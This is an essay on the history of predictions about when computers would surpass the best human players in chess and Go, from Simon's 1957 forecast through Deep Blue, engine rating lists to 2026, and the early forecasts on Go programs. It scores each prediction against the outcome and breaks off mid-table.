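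According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), programmers could not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958. In 1966, one year before Simon's deadline, MIT's MacHack-6 became the first program to play like an average tournament player, with a rating of around 1500.

Simon later defended the prediction. In *Computer Chess*, published in Dr. Dobb's, the AI researcher Stephen Coles recalls asking him about it in the 1960s. Simon seemed embarrassed but replied that he had meant ten years of serious effort, and that fewer people had worked on the problem than he had assumed. Nobody can check this version, because he had never said how much work counted as a year of effort. Later accounts also changed the prediction. Coles writes that Simon forecast that a computer would "routinely" beat the best player. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction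 Ahead of its Time* reports that he forecast a win over a grandmaster, which happened nine years before the win over Kasparov.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, made the next famous forecast in August 1968. After losing a casual game at a party in Edinburgh to David Levy, the Scottish champion, he said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls offering to bet £500, more than half his annual salary. Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, immediately took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Two more computer scientists joined later, and the stakes rose to £1,250. One of them, Seymour Papert, would have preferred a five-year limit.

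Levy won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, scoring 3½–1½ against Chess 4.7, the leading program from Northwestern University. His 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 rating points, but Levy thought the real gap was at least 200, because his one loss came from deliberately trying a reckless opening. He won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in December 1989, 21 years after McCarthy bet that a program would do so within ten.

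The sceptics did no better. Around 1973 Levy wrote that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. But by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters. Kasparov answered "No way" when a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

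### Levy's trend line and the 1989 survey

In 1986 Levy extended the trend line of chess program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it reached world-champion level in 1994. The projection presumably first appeared in his 1986 article, *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). The figures appear in Jay Whitley's summary of the first chapter of *How Computers Play Chess*, a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn. Whitley posted the summary to a chess newsgroup in March 1993, in the thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993).

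The same chapter contained a survey from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated the year in which a program would be able to "defeat the human World Champion". The mean answer was 2005, leaving out anyone who said never, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. The median is the better summary because it can count "never" as a very late date, and a few distant years have little effect on it.

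Individual answers ranged from 1994 to never. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chips, said 1994, Larry Kaufman said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, said 2000. Levy said 2014, twenty years after the date his own trend line gave, and David Cahlander said never. Levy may have doubted that faster searching would be enough. His chapter in a book that came out of the Edmonton championship, with a preface by Ken Thompson (1990), covers the chess knowledge that programs would need to beat Kasparov.

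It is also unclear whether the respondents were predicting defeat in a single game or in a match. When Whitley put the question to the newsgroup, one reader asked which he meant, and gave 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another gave 1993 and 2003. A third thought no match would ever take place, because a champion who had lost one game to a machine would have no reason to play on. Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, said he had understood "defeat" to mean losing a match.

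By then Hyatt had also changed his forecast, to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years on how a program should judge a passed pawn with no neighbouring pawns to support it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program could not search far enough ahead to tell which. His analysis of this weakness was detailed and quite possibly correct, but such an analysis is a poor guide to how long a weakness will matter, and his new forecast was much worse than his old one.

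People who expected an early result were just as confident. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) reports that Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech was Deep Thought's main rival, predicted that a computer would beat the human champions in four years. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery made the same prediction in the COMPUTE! article *Deep Thought* (1990).

### Extrapolating from search speed

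The Deep Thought team, three of whose members had moved to IBM by 1990, based its forecast on a machine it was planning to build. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, had an official US rating of 2552 and had performed above 2600 since reaching that speed. The next machine was to examine a billion positions a second. Hsu and colleagues applied the rule of about 200 rating points per ply. Each extra ply takes six times the computing, so a thousandfold increase in speed would add nearly four plies (6⁴ is 1,296), or roughly 800 points. That gave a rating of 3400, which they put 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected the machine to beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

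Kasparov said that a machine of that speed might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players would prepare for its particular weaknesses. Hsu later came to a similar view. In his slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he calls Deep Thought a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to learn its mistakes and exploit them. If so, a rating earned in single games against many opponents would overstate a machine's chances against one well-prepared champion.

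Alliot (1990) reports in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* that the French commentator Pierre Nolot disputed the article's conclusion. Nolot pointed out that a machine with the article's projected rating of 3400 would lose perhaps one game in 25 to Kasparov, so the team should have predicted a massacre instead of a "serious challenge". Hsu replied in the same thread that the 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

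Robinson (1995) expected less from speed, estimating that above a rating of 2500 each doubling added only about 40 points, about half what the team's rule implied. A thousandfold increase in speed, or ten doublings, would then add 400 points instead of 800, bringing the rating to near 3000. Robinson added that nobody really knew how such a lopsided player would fare against the best grandmasters, and recalled the overconfidence of the scientists who had lost to Levy.

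### The curves of Coles and Moravec

Coles made the most explicit rating forecast, probably in late 1993, judging by the events his article describes. He fitted one straight line to the ratings of the machines, which had gained 800 points in 20 years, and another to those of the best humans, who had gained 40. The lines rose 40 and 2 points a year and met in 1997 at about 2820. Kasparov's rating during the 1997 match was 2820.

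Coles's forecast is less impressive than it looks. A line that rises 40 points a year to 2820 in 1997 would be at 2660 in 1993, but Coles gives the best machine of that time, Deep Thought II, a rating of only "2,550-plus". If we start from 2550 and keep his slopes, the crossing moves to about the year 2000. The machine's rating was probably also on the American scale, which ran higher than FIDE's. Levy put the difference at about 150 points in 1978, and the Deep Thought team's figure for Kasparov's record, 2900, is 100 points above the 2800 that Nolot used. Taking another 100 points off the machine's rating delays the crossing until 2002 or 2003. Together, the changes in starting point and scale shift the forecast by more than five years, while the 10-point tolerance Coles gave shifts it by only about three months at his net slope.

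Coles also doubted his own trend line, noting that an extra ply seemed to add only about 100 points beyond master level, so progress might flatten. But he found the news from IBM more persuasive. The company planned to finish a 1,000-processor machine by the end of 1993 and arrange a match with Kasparov in the first half of 1994, so he suggested the real date might be 1994. This inside information made his forecast worse, because IBM's schedule slipped. The first chips for the new machine arrived in September 1995, and they had faults.

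The roboticist Hans Moravec published a similar curve after the event, in *Agony to ecstasy* (1998). It shows machine ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 46 points a year and 270 points per tenfold increase in sequences explored, close to the 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power that Thompson, Ge and Manso later found. The early part of the curve is doubtful because AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources and no program played by the full rules in 1956.

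### The two Deep Blue matches

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It had 216 chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions a second (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). It won the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match 4–2.

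For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the IBM team more than doubled the number of chips, to 480. The machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, an eighth of the billion planned in 1990. In three minutes it typically searched every line 12 plies deep and some lines deeper. The team spent most of the year between the matches on the evaluation function, which scores positions, and raised the number of features it could recognise from about 6,400 to over 8,000.

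Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points in the six games, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He won the first game comfortably. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned, but other players soon discovered that the final position was a draw. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a known opening mistake on move seven and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

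The two matches also test the forecasts based on search speed. The table shows what each rule predicts at the speeds Deep Blue reached, starting from the Deep Thought team's ratings of 2600 for a machine searching 750,000 positions a second and 2900 for Kasparov.

| Value of doubling the speed | Rating in 1996 | Expected points in 1996 | Rating in 1997 | Expected points in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
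| 77 points (200 per ply) | 3070–3150 | 4.4–4.8 | 3170 | 5.0 |
| 40 points | 2840–2880 | 2.5–2.8 | 2900 | 3.0 |
| Deep Blue's actual score | | 2 | | 3.5 |

The team's rule predicts more than nine points from the twelve games, but Deep Blue scored 5½, a miss too large to blame on chance. Robinson's 40 points per doubling fits well, though perhaps for the wrong reasons, since it attributes to speed the gains from everything else that had improved since Deep Thought. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued that doubling the speed between the matches had added only a fraction of a ply, and that most of that year's improvement came from chess knowledge.

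### Which milestone Deep Blue met

Deep Blue won one game against the world champion in 1996 and a match in 1997. Its builders' goal had been to win a match. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) defines the computer chess problem as beating the world champion in a match at tournament speed. The team received the Fredkin prize, a long-standing $100,000 award for winning such a match.

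Neither the 1996 match nor the 1997 match showed that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. The 1996 result put it 120 points below him, at a little under 2700. In 1997 it scored 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated 2820. That gives a performance rating of about 2880, but with a standard error of around 100 points, and a clearly weaker player sometimes wins a six-game match. Over both matches Deep Blue scored 46%, which implies a rating about 30 points below Kasparov's.

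There were too few games to settle the question. The full 1996 machine played six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. A smaller version with 24 chips scored 2½ out of 6 against three American grandmasters before the first match and 3 out of 4 against two others before the second. Judging the moves instead of the results doesn't help much. JBNielsen's *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, an amateur analysis with a modern engine, rated Deep Blue's play in 1996 at 2713 and Kasparov's at 2661, although Kasparov had won by two points.

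People who followed the rematch closely were cautious about Deep Blue's strength. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to prove itself against other top grandmasters. In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with the result and with extrapolations from search speed and from yearly rating gains. He placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but not clearly ahead of Kasparov.

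### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores each forecast against the event it named, which in most rows is the 1997 match win. A minus sign means the forecast was too early.

| Forecast | Method | Year given | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | judgement | 1967 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| McCarthy, 1968 (program beats Levy) | judgement | 1978 | 10 | 21 | −11 |
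| Levy, 1986 | rating trend | 1994 | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Kasparov, 1988 (program beats a grandmaster) | judgement | 2000 or later | 12 or more | under 1 | +12 or more |
| Berliner, 1989 | judgement | 1993 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Survey median, 1989 | 43 experts | about 2000 | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| Survey mean, 1989 | 43 experts | 2005 | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Hsu, in the survey | judgement | 1994 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Kaufman, in the survey | judgement | 1995 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
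| Hyatt, in the survey | judgement | 2000 | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| Levy, in the survey | judgement | 2014 | 25 | 8 | +17 |
| Cahlander, in the survey | judgement | never | – | 8 | no finite error |
| Adams, 1990 | judgement | 1994 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Deep Thought team, 1990 | search speed | 1992 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Hyatt, 1993 | judgement | 2010–2020 | 17–27 | 4 | +13 to +23 |
| Coles, 1993 | rating trend | 1997 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
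| Coles, 1993 | planned hardware | 1994 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Moravec's curve is missing because he drew it after the result was known. The two rating trends did well, and Levy's is the more impressive because he made it eleven years ahead. But it was no more accurate than the survey's median, since both missed by three years, in opposite directions. The forecasts based on hardware plans were all too early, mostly because chips took longer to build than their designers expected.

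These scores depend on the milestone. Levy's and Coles's trend lines both forecast when machines would reach the champion's *rating*, and the match did not show that they had. According to AI Impacts, the best machine did not pass the best human on the Swedish rating list until 2006. Measured against that date, Levy's trend was twelve years too early and Coles's nine, while the survey's mean, one of the worst entries in the table, missed by one year. The Swedish list rates programs on ordinary computers, so 2006 is probably too late for the best machine of any kind. If Levy was right to place Deep Blue level with the top few players, the best machine passed the best human's rating between 1997 and 2006.

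### Method or luck

The trend method deserves more credit if forecasters using other years would have got similar answers. Hsu and colleagues give enough ratings to test this: about 1500 in 1966, 2000 in 1979, 2200 in 1983 and 2552 in 1990. The table shows when a straight line from the 1966 rating through each later one would reach the champion's rating, using both 2800 (Kasparov on FIDE's scale) and 2900 (the team's figure).

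| Second point on the line | Points per year | Reaches 2800 | Reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 in 1979 | 38 | 2000 | 2002 |
| 2200 in 1983 | 41 | 1998 | 2000 |
| 2552 in 1990 | 44 | 1996 | 1998 |

All six dates fall within five years of the match. A forecaster in 1979 could have come this close almost two decades ahead, when well-informed people disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the world champion. The exercise benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 1979 knew what Kasparov's rating would be. The 1966 figure is also approximate. Still, the method relies on a steady slope, and the slope barely changed over 24 years while programmers moved from university mainframes to supercomputers and then to custom chips.

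Coles got the exact year right by luck. A different starting point could have moved his answer by five years or more, and the result of the 1997 match depended on two games. If Kasparov had played on and found the draw in the second game, or had drawn the sixth, the match would have ended 3–3. He asked for a ten-game rematch that autumn, but Levy doubted that there would be another match unless the world title was at stake. After a tie, the outcome of both trend forecasts would have depended on someone organising and paying for another match.

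## Chess ratings after Deep Blue, 1998 to 2026

IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, but grandmasters still played commercial programs on ordinary computers and a few special-purpose machines. By 2003, these had faced enough human opponents for the statistician Jeff Sonas, whose later work led to FIDE's 2024 rating adjustment, to look for a trend. He found one but argued against extending it.

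### The deadlock of 2003

Sonas (2003), in *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?*, collected 742 games from the previous fifteen years in which a FIDE-rated human played one of the eight best programs of the time. He calculated the programs' performance rating for each three-year period and found that it rose by about 30 points a year. Because human ratings come from games against other improving humans, this figure is already the programs' gain relative to human players.

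In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) then divided the human opponents at a rating of 2550, which only about 200 players in the world exceeded. The programs' recent progress had come entirely from games against the weaker group. In the previous two or three years, programs had entered seven tournaments against players below 2550 and had won at least four more games than they lost in each, a margin almost unheard of before mid-2001. Players between 2550 and 2700 still scored 35 to 40% against programs, as they had a few years earlier. Against players above 2700, the last seven events had all ended level, and neither side had won one in five years.

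Sonas concluded that the top human players were improving as fast as the top programs and that the two might "still be deadlocked" in ten years. But if the two sides were level in 2003 and programs kept to the overall trend of gaining 30 points a year, programs would lead by 90 points in 2006 and score about 63% against the best humans.

### The matches of 2004 to 2006

The deadlock lasted about one more year. In October 2004, three programs beat three grandmasters 8½–3½ in Bilbao, according to ChessBase. The humans were rated 2757, 2710 and 2576 (*Bilbao Man vs Machine*), so the machines' joint performance rating was about 2835. Fritz, running on a laptop, and Hydra, a special-purpose machine with 16 processors, each scored 3½ out of 4. In 2005, the machines won a second Bilbao match 8–4 against three grandmasters, including Ruslan Ponomariov, who beat Fritz in one game (ChessBase's *Throwback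 Thursday*, 2024).

In June 2005 Hydra, now with 32 processors, met the English grandmaster Michael Adams, the world's number seven, in London. It won five games and drew one. The usual formula gives a performance rating of about 3160 for scoring 5½ out of 6 against a player rated 2741. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), Sonas objected that 55 out of 60 would give the same figure but be far more impressive. His own estimate was about 2850, after allowing for the shortness of the match.

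Even that lower estimate put Hydra level with Kasparov's record rating of 2851. If 40% of games are draws, a player rated 110 points above Adams would score 5½ or more in only about 5% of six-game matches, so the result is some evidence that Hydra was stronger than that estimate.

World champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he missed winning chances in two games and overlooked a mate in one move in another. Deep Fritz's score corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. If Kramnik had drawn the game in which he overlooked the mate, the lead would have been 58 points. The 90-point lead predicted from the trend falls between these figures, but six games are too few to distinguish a 90-point lead from no lead.

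### What hid the trend

Sonas saw no progress against strong players partly because there were few games. If each of two three-year periods held 50 games against players above 2550, half of them draws, the change in performance rating between the periods would have a standard error of about 50 points. Steady progress would have added 90 points, so a flat result is less than two standard errors below that. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003), Donninger, the statistician who programmed Hydra, had already criticised an earlier article by Sonas for giving ratings without confidence intervals.

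The seven tied matches are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two equal players who draw half their games tie a four-game match only 27% of the time, so equality alone would produce about two ties in seven. Something else must have contributed, most obviously luck. A reader's comment under Sonas's article suggests another factor, saying that people, not the program, decided to accept Kasparov's draw offer in his 2003 match against the program Junior.

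The choice of opponents distorts the overall trend more than it distorts the flat part. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, described two tournaments in Argentina in which the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 each time. Its opponents averaged 2445 in one and about 120 points less in the other, so its performance ratings were about 2740 and 2620. He found that top programs scored less than the Elo formula predicts against much weaker humans and more against players above 2600. Donninger thought this was a known fault of the Elo model, which underestimates the weaker player's chances. Either way, a program's performance rating rises when it faces stronger opponents. This could account for some of the 30 points a year, but it can't explain a lack of progress against opponents in the same rating band.

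Anti-computer play is a better explanation. Kasparov and Kramnik spent months before their matches looking for weaknesses in the programs, with teams of assistants, and Kramnik insisted on a copy of the program he was to face. *How (not) to play chess against computers* (Sonas, 2003) reported that players who often won by sacrificing material did worse against machines than their ratings suggested. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov all played at least 200 points below expectation. A grandmaster could therefore gain many points against computers by changing habits, without becoming better against people.

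Such a gain happens only once. If it is worth 100 points and machines gain 30 a year, it delays the crossing by about three years. That fits the pattern of level matches followed by defeats. Adams's match is a less clear test because he hardly prepared. In the interview *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'* (Arghandewal, 2005), he said that he had signed the contract a month before the match, worked intensely for about a week and had only 20 published Hydra games to study. But he guessed that better preparation would have changed the score only from 5½–½ to 5–1. Kramnik repeatedly aimed for quiet positions, the standard advice against computers, but The Washington Times (2006) noted that Deep Fritz handled those very well too.

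Match length also affected the results. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, found that computers did progressively better as a match went on, probably because the human tired, though he saw no such effect in tournaments. He estimated that Kasparov would play 40 rating points weaker in the third and fourth games of his next match, and 130 points weaker in a fifth and sixth if the match had been longer (Sonas 2003, *Putting his money where his stats are*). A forecast for a six-game match therefore needs a different human rating from one for a two-game match.

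Old hardware doesn't explain the deadlock. In the games Sonas counted against 2700-rated players, the programs ran on state-of-the-art machines. Deep Fritz later beat Kramnik while running on two ordinary processors and searching about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's speed in 1997. Old hardware does affect the engine rating lists, which are the usual source for dating when engines overtook top human players.

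### How testers make the engine lists

Members of the Swedish association, known as SSDF, ran commercial programs on specified computers and had them play long matches at tournament speed. A program could use its own library of opening moves and think during the opponent's turn. Members rated each version of a program separately. By May 2023 the rating list was based on 162,991 games between 435 combinations of program and computer, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

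CCRL, another group of volunteers, works on a larger scale and standardises its tests more. Its blitz list of May 2026 is based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026). The programs are not allowed to think during the opponent's turn, and they start from a general opening library instead of their own. The testers have different computers, so they adjust the time limits to match the speed of one reference processor, as Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. He advises readers to consult other lists as well.

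Both lists measure how engines score against other engines. SSDF tried to keep its ratings comparable to human ratings, but it had very little data. From 1991 it based the level of the whole list on 337 tournament games that programs had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. By 2000 the best programs were clearly scoring worse against humans than their ratings implied. The association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, compared the list with about 100 newer games and lowered every rating by 100 points.

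The correction was rough, because a hundred games leave a standard error of 25 to 35 points, Karlsson had to guess the effect of differences in hardware, and more than 80% of the humans were rated below 2550. Sonas thought the list immediately began drifting upwards again. He estimated that it gained about 40 points a year from hardware and 30 from software, but doubted that either gain carried over fully to games against people. A program that looks 17 moves ahead has a large advantage over one that looks 15 moves ahead, but a human who sees much less far ahead may hardly notice the difference.

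### The crossing of 2006

Grace found that the rating of SSDF's top program rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, at 50 points a year. AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the best humans in rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. The choice of human hardly affects this date, since 2902 also exceeds the later human record of 2882.

The rating scale matters more. The top SSDF rating rose from 2607 at the end of 2000 to 2902, held by Rybka, six years later, a gain of 49 points a year. If machines were gaining only 30 points a year on humans, as in Sonas's data, Rybka's rating on the human scale was about 2787 and the crossing came around the end of 2008. But SSDF ran Rybka on a 1200 MHz processor it had used for its top programs since 2001. When SSDF changed computers in 2008, the average program gained 120 points. Adding those points to Rybka's rating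 gives 2907, which puts the crossing back in 2006.

The two corrections happen to cancel, and either could be wrong by 50 points or more. Matches against humans provide a check. Level results up to 2003 make it unlikely that machines had pulled clearly ahead in the late 1990s, and Hydra's win over Adams suggests that the best machine had passed the best human by mid-2005. The experts at the 1989 championship had predicted 2005 on average, and Levy's trend line had given a date eleven years earlier.

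### The jump of 2008

SSDF's top rating rose 303 points in a year, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 for Deep Rybka 3 a year later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts this jump as four years of progress, because it compares the new rating with a trend line. A straight line fitted to the top ratings from 1984 to 2007 rises 53 points a year and reaches about 3026 in 2008, which is 212 points below Deep Rybka 3's rating. Dividing the full 303-point rise by 50 points a year would instead give about six years of progress.

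The testers' computer upgrade that year accounts for 120 points, more than half of the break in the SSDF trend. The new program accounts for the remaining 92, which is less than two years of progress.

Processors had improved every year since 2001, but the testers recorded none of that progress until they bought the new machines. Spread over seven years, the 120 points from that upgrade would have added about 17 a year to the trend, and nobody would have seen a jump. The testers then kept the new computers for years, and the list's top rating barely moved between 2008 and 2013, from 3238 to 3241. A forecaster who looked only at those five years would have thought that computer chess had stopped improving.

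Changes in statistical method can also shift ratings. Banks told Grace that several late jumps in CCRL's top rating most likely came from experiments with how the group calculated ratings. Small samples at the top add noise. In SSDF's May 2023 list, a version of the neural-network program Lc0 became the first to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. By the end of that year, when SSDF stopped publishing, the top rating was 3586.

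### What a rating of 3650 means

By 2026 Stockfish, the leading engine, had several very different ratings. In the table, Chess324 and Fischer random are variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and CEGT is another group that tests engines.

| List | Date | Engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT (Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*) | February 2026 | Stockfish 18, one processor | 3612 |
| CCRL blitz | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1, eight processors | 3792 |
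| CCRL Chess324 (Banks) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| Stefan Pohl's list (Pohl (2026)) | December 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3875 |
| CCRL Fischer random (Banks) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4093 |

Stockfish 18 appears four times, and its highest and lowest ratings are 481 points apart. The lists differ in speed, openings and opponents, but the main difference is that each has its own zero point. Pohl, for example, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905. He writes that engine chess has had no "realistic" Elo numbers since engines became superhuman, and calls his unit Celo, for computer Elo.

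An engine's rating of 3650 measures how it scores against the other engines on its list. Taken literally, that rating would put the engine 768 points above the human record of 2882, and a human at the record rating would have an expected score of 1.2%, or one draw in about 42 games. That prediction depends on a long chain of comparisons in which engines beat slightly weaker engines, going back to programs that last played strong humans many years ago. Any error in the early comparisons carries through to the current rating, and the formula assumes that all the differences add up. The human might well score above 1.2%, since Sonas found that programs scored below expectation against much weaker people.

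Progress is still measurable within a single rating list. On Pohl's rating list, Stockfish rose from 3811 for the June 2023 version to 3905 for the September 2026 version, about 30 points a year. To measure this progress, Pohl has to start the games from openings that favour White, because balanced openings would lead to more draws and bunch the ratings together. In 39,000 games from openings that favour White, White won 36.5%, Black won 0.1%, and the rest were draws.

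### A ceiling at 4000

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no player or program will ever exceed a rating of 4000. He argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a strong enough engine can steer every game to a draw, and even a perfect opponent can't gain points by beating it. He estimates that engines reach this level at around 4000. Much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT. Friedel told it to draw a rating curve that levels off at 4000, so the curve is not independent evidence for the number.

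The argument that ratings have a ceiling is sound if chess is a draw, as most experts believe. Like Regan's argument about draws, though, it limits only how far ratings can rise above those of today's engines. That limit is 191 points if today's engines can draw half their games against a perfect player. The ceiling itself depends on the rating list, so adding 191 to Stockfish 18's ratings gives 3803 on CEGT's list and 4284 on CCRL's Fischer random list. Around 2010, one of Friedel's readers calculated a ceiling of about 3800 from the way draws became more common as engines got stronger and had more time, but the reader now prefers 3700.

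Unbeatable engines can also have different ratings. They will draw with each other, but if one sets more problems for weaker opponents and wins more of those games, it will have the higher rating. The maximum rating therefore depends on who else is in the pool.

Sixteen engines already had ratings above 4000 on CCRL's Fischer random list two weeks after Friedel's article appeared. Friedel meant ordinary chess, so this doesn't refute him, and some of the shuffled positions may give White more winning chances. Pohl's list will be a closer test, though it uses openings chosen to avoid draws. If Stockfish gains 30 points a year on that list, it will pass 4000 around the end of 2029.

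## Go and the arrival of AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the best Go programs still needed a large head start against strong amateurs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. Google wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that the milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted", but a forecaster who extended the trend in Go programs' strength in 2011 had missed the date by only a year.

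### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller steps between ranks.

Go players use the difference in their ranks to set a handicap that makes the game even. If a 3-dan amateur meets a 1-kyu player, who is three grades weaker, the weaker player puts three stones on the board before the stronger one moves, and each should then win about half the time. A rank difference therefore measures the handicap the weaker player needs, while an Elo difference measures how often that player wins without one.

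To compare programs with people, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts amateur and professional ranks on one scale. Each amateur grade counts as one stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone. A professional 1-dan equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, which places a professional 9-dan at 9. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½, because a "one-stone" handicap only lets Black move first without giving White the usual compensation, an advantage of about half a stone.

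At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals of about 6-dan strength each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, the leading program of the time. One won and two lost. Handtalk was therefore about 10½ grades weaker than 6 dan, or roughly 6 kyu. On a scale where 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1, Handtalk stood at about −5 and a top professional at 9.

The scale is rough because it treats ranks from different countries and servers as equal, although they differ considerably, and assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level. The programs also ran on very different hardware, from two-core laptops at a 2014 event to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs) that AlphaGo used in 2015.

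### Progress before 2015

The longest early series of results comes from the Ing Cup, a competition for Go programs that ran until 2000. The winner could play strong trainee professionals for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. According to Grace, programs improved by a little under one stone a year, in bursts. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during one three-year period. Some of this unevenness arose because the prizes were set two stones apart.

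Progress then stalled. Faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, though they still helped chess programs. A Go player has around 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Even ideal pruning only reduces the 250 to roughly its square root, so looking one ply deeper takes about 16 times the computing. If computer speed doubles every two years, each extra ply takes eight years of hardware progress. Programmers also didn't know how to write a reliable formula for judging an unfinished Go position.

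Monte Carlo tree search solved both problems in 2006. The program plays semi-random games to the end and counts who won, so it doesn't have to judge unfinished positions. It can also divide these games among many processors, which made extra computing power useful again. Programs became strong on small boards first. Chang-Shing Lee's 2016 review of human–computer competitions reproduces a certificate that the Taiwan Go Association gave the program MoGoTW in 2010 for playing at amateur 3-dan level on a 9×9 board.

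On the full board, the best record comes from KGS, a server where programs played ordinary users and were ranked the same way. Grace found that the program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013, and that other programs improved at a similar rate. In March 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat the veteran professional 9-dan Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap, which suggests a strength of about 5½ dan. The following year it played Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, without a handicap. It won the first game but lost the match, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. By then, programs were gaining much less than one dan a year.

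### A crossing in 2015, 2020 or 2024

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. At Zen's pace of one dan a year, a 5-dan program would reach the level of a professional 9-dan in that time. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) counts the forecast as one year early. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

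In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Game AI specialist Alex Champandard reported that colleagues at a gathering around then generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and invented Monte Carlo tree search, thought in 2014 that beating a top player might take another ten years. DeepMind's staff later mentioned experts who had expected to wait a decade or more, but Brundage points out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. The claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early rests on a handful of quoted opinions, though Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone.

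A forecaster could have reached any of these dates by extending a straight line through past ratings. On the stone scale, Handtalk was at −5 at the end of 1997, Crazy Stone was at 5.5 in March 2013, and the best programs before AlphaGo were at about 6 in October 2015. The table shows when different lines reach 9, the level of a top professional.

| Data used for the slope | Starting point | Grades per year | Reaches 9 |
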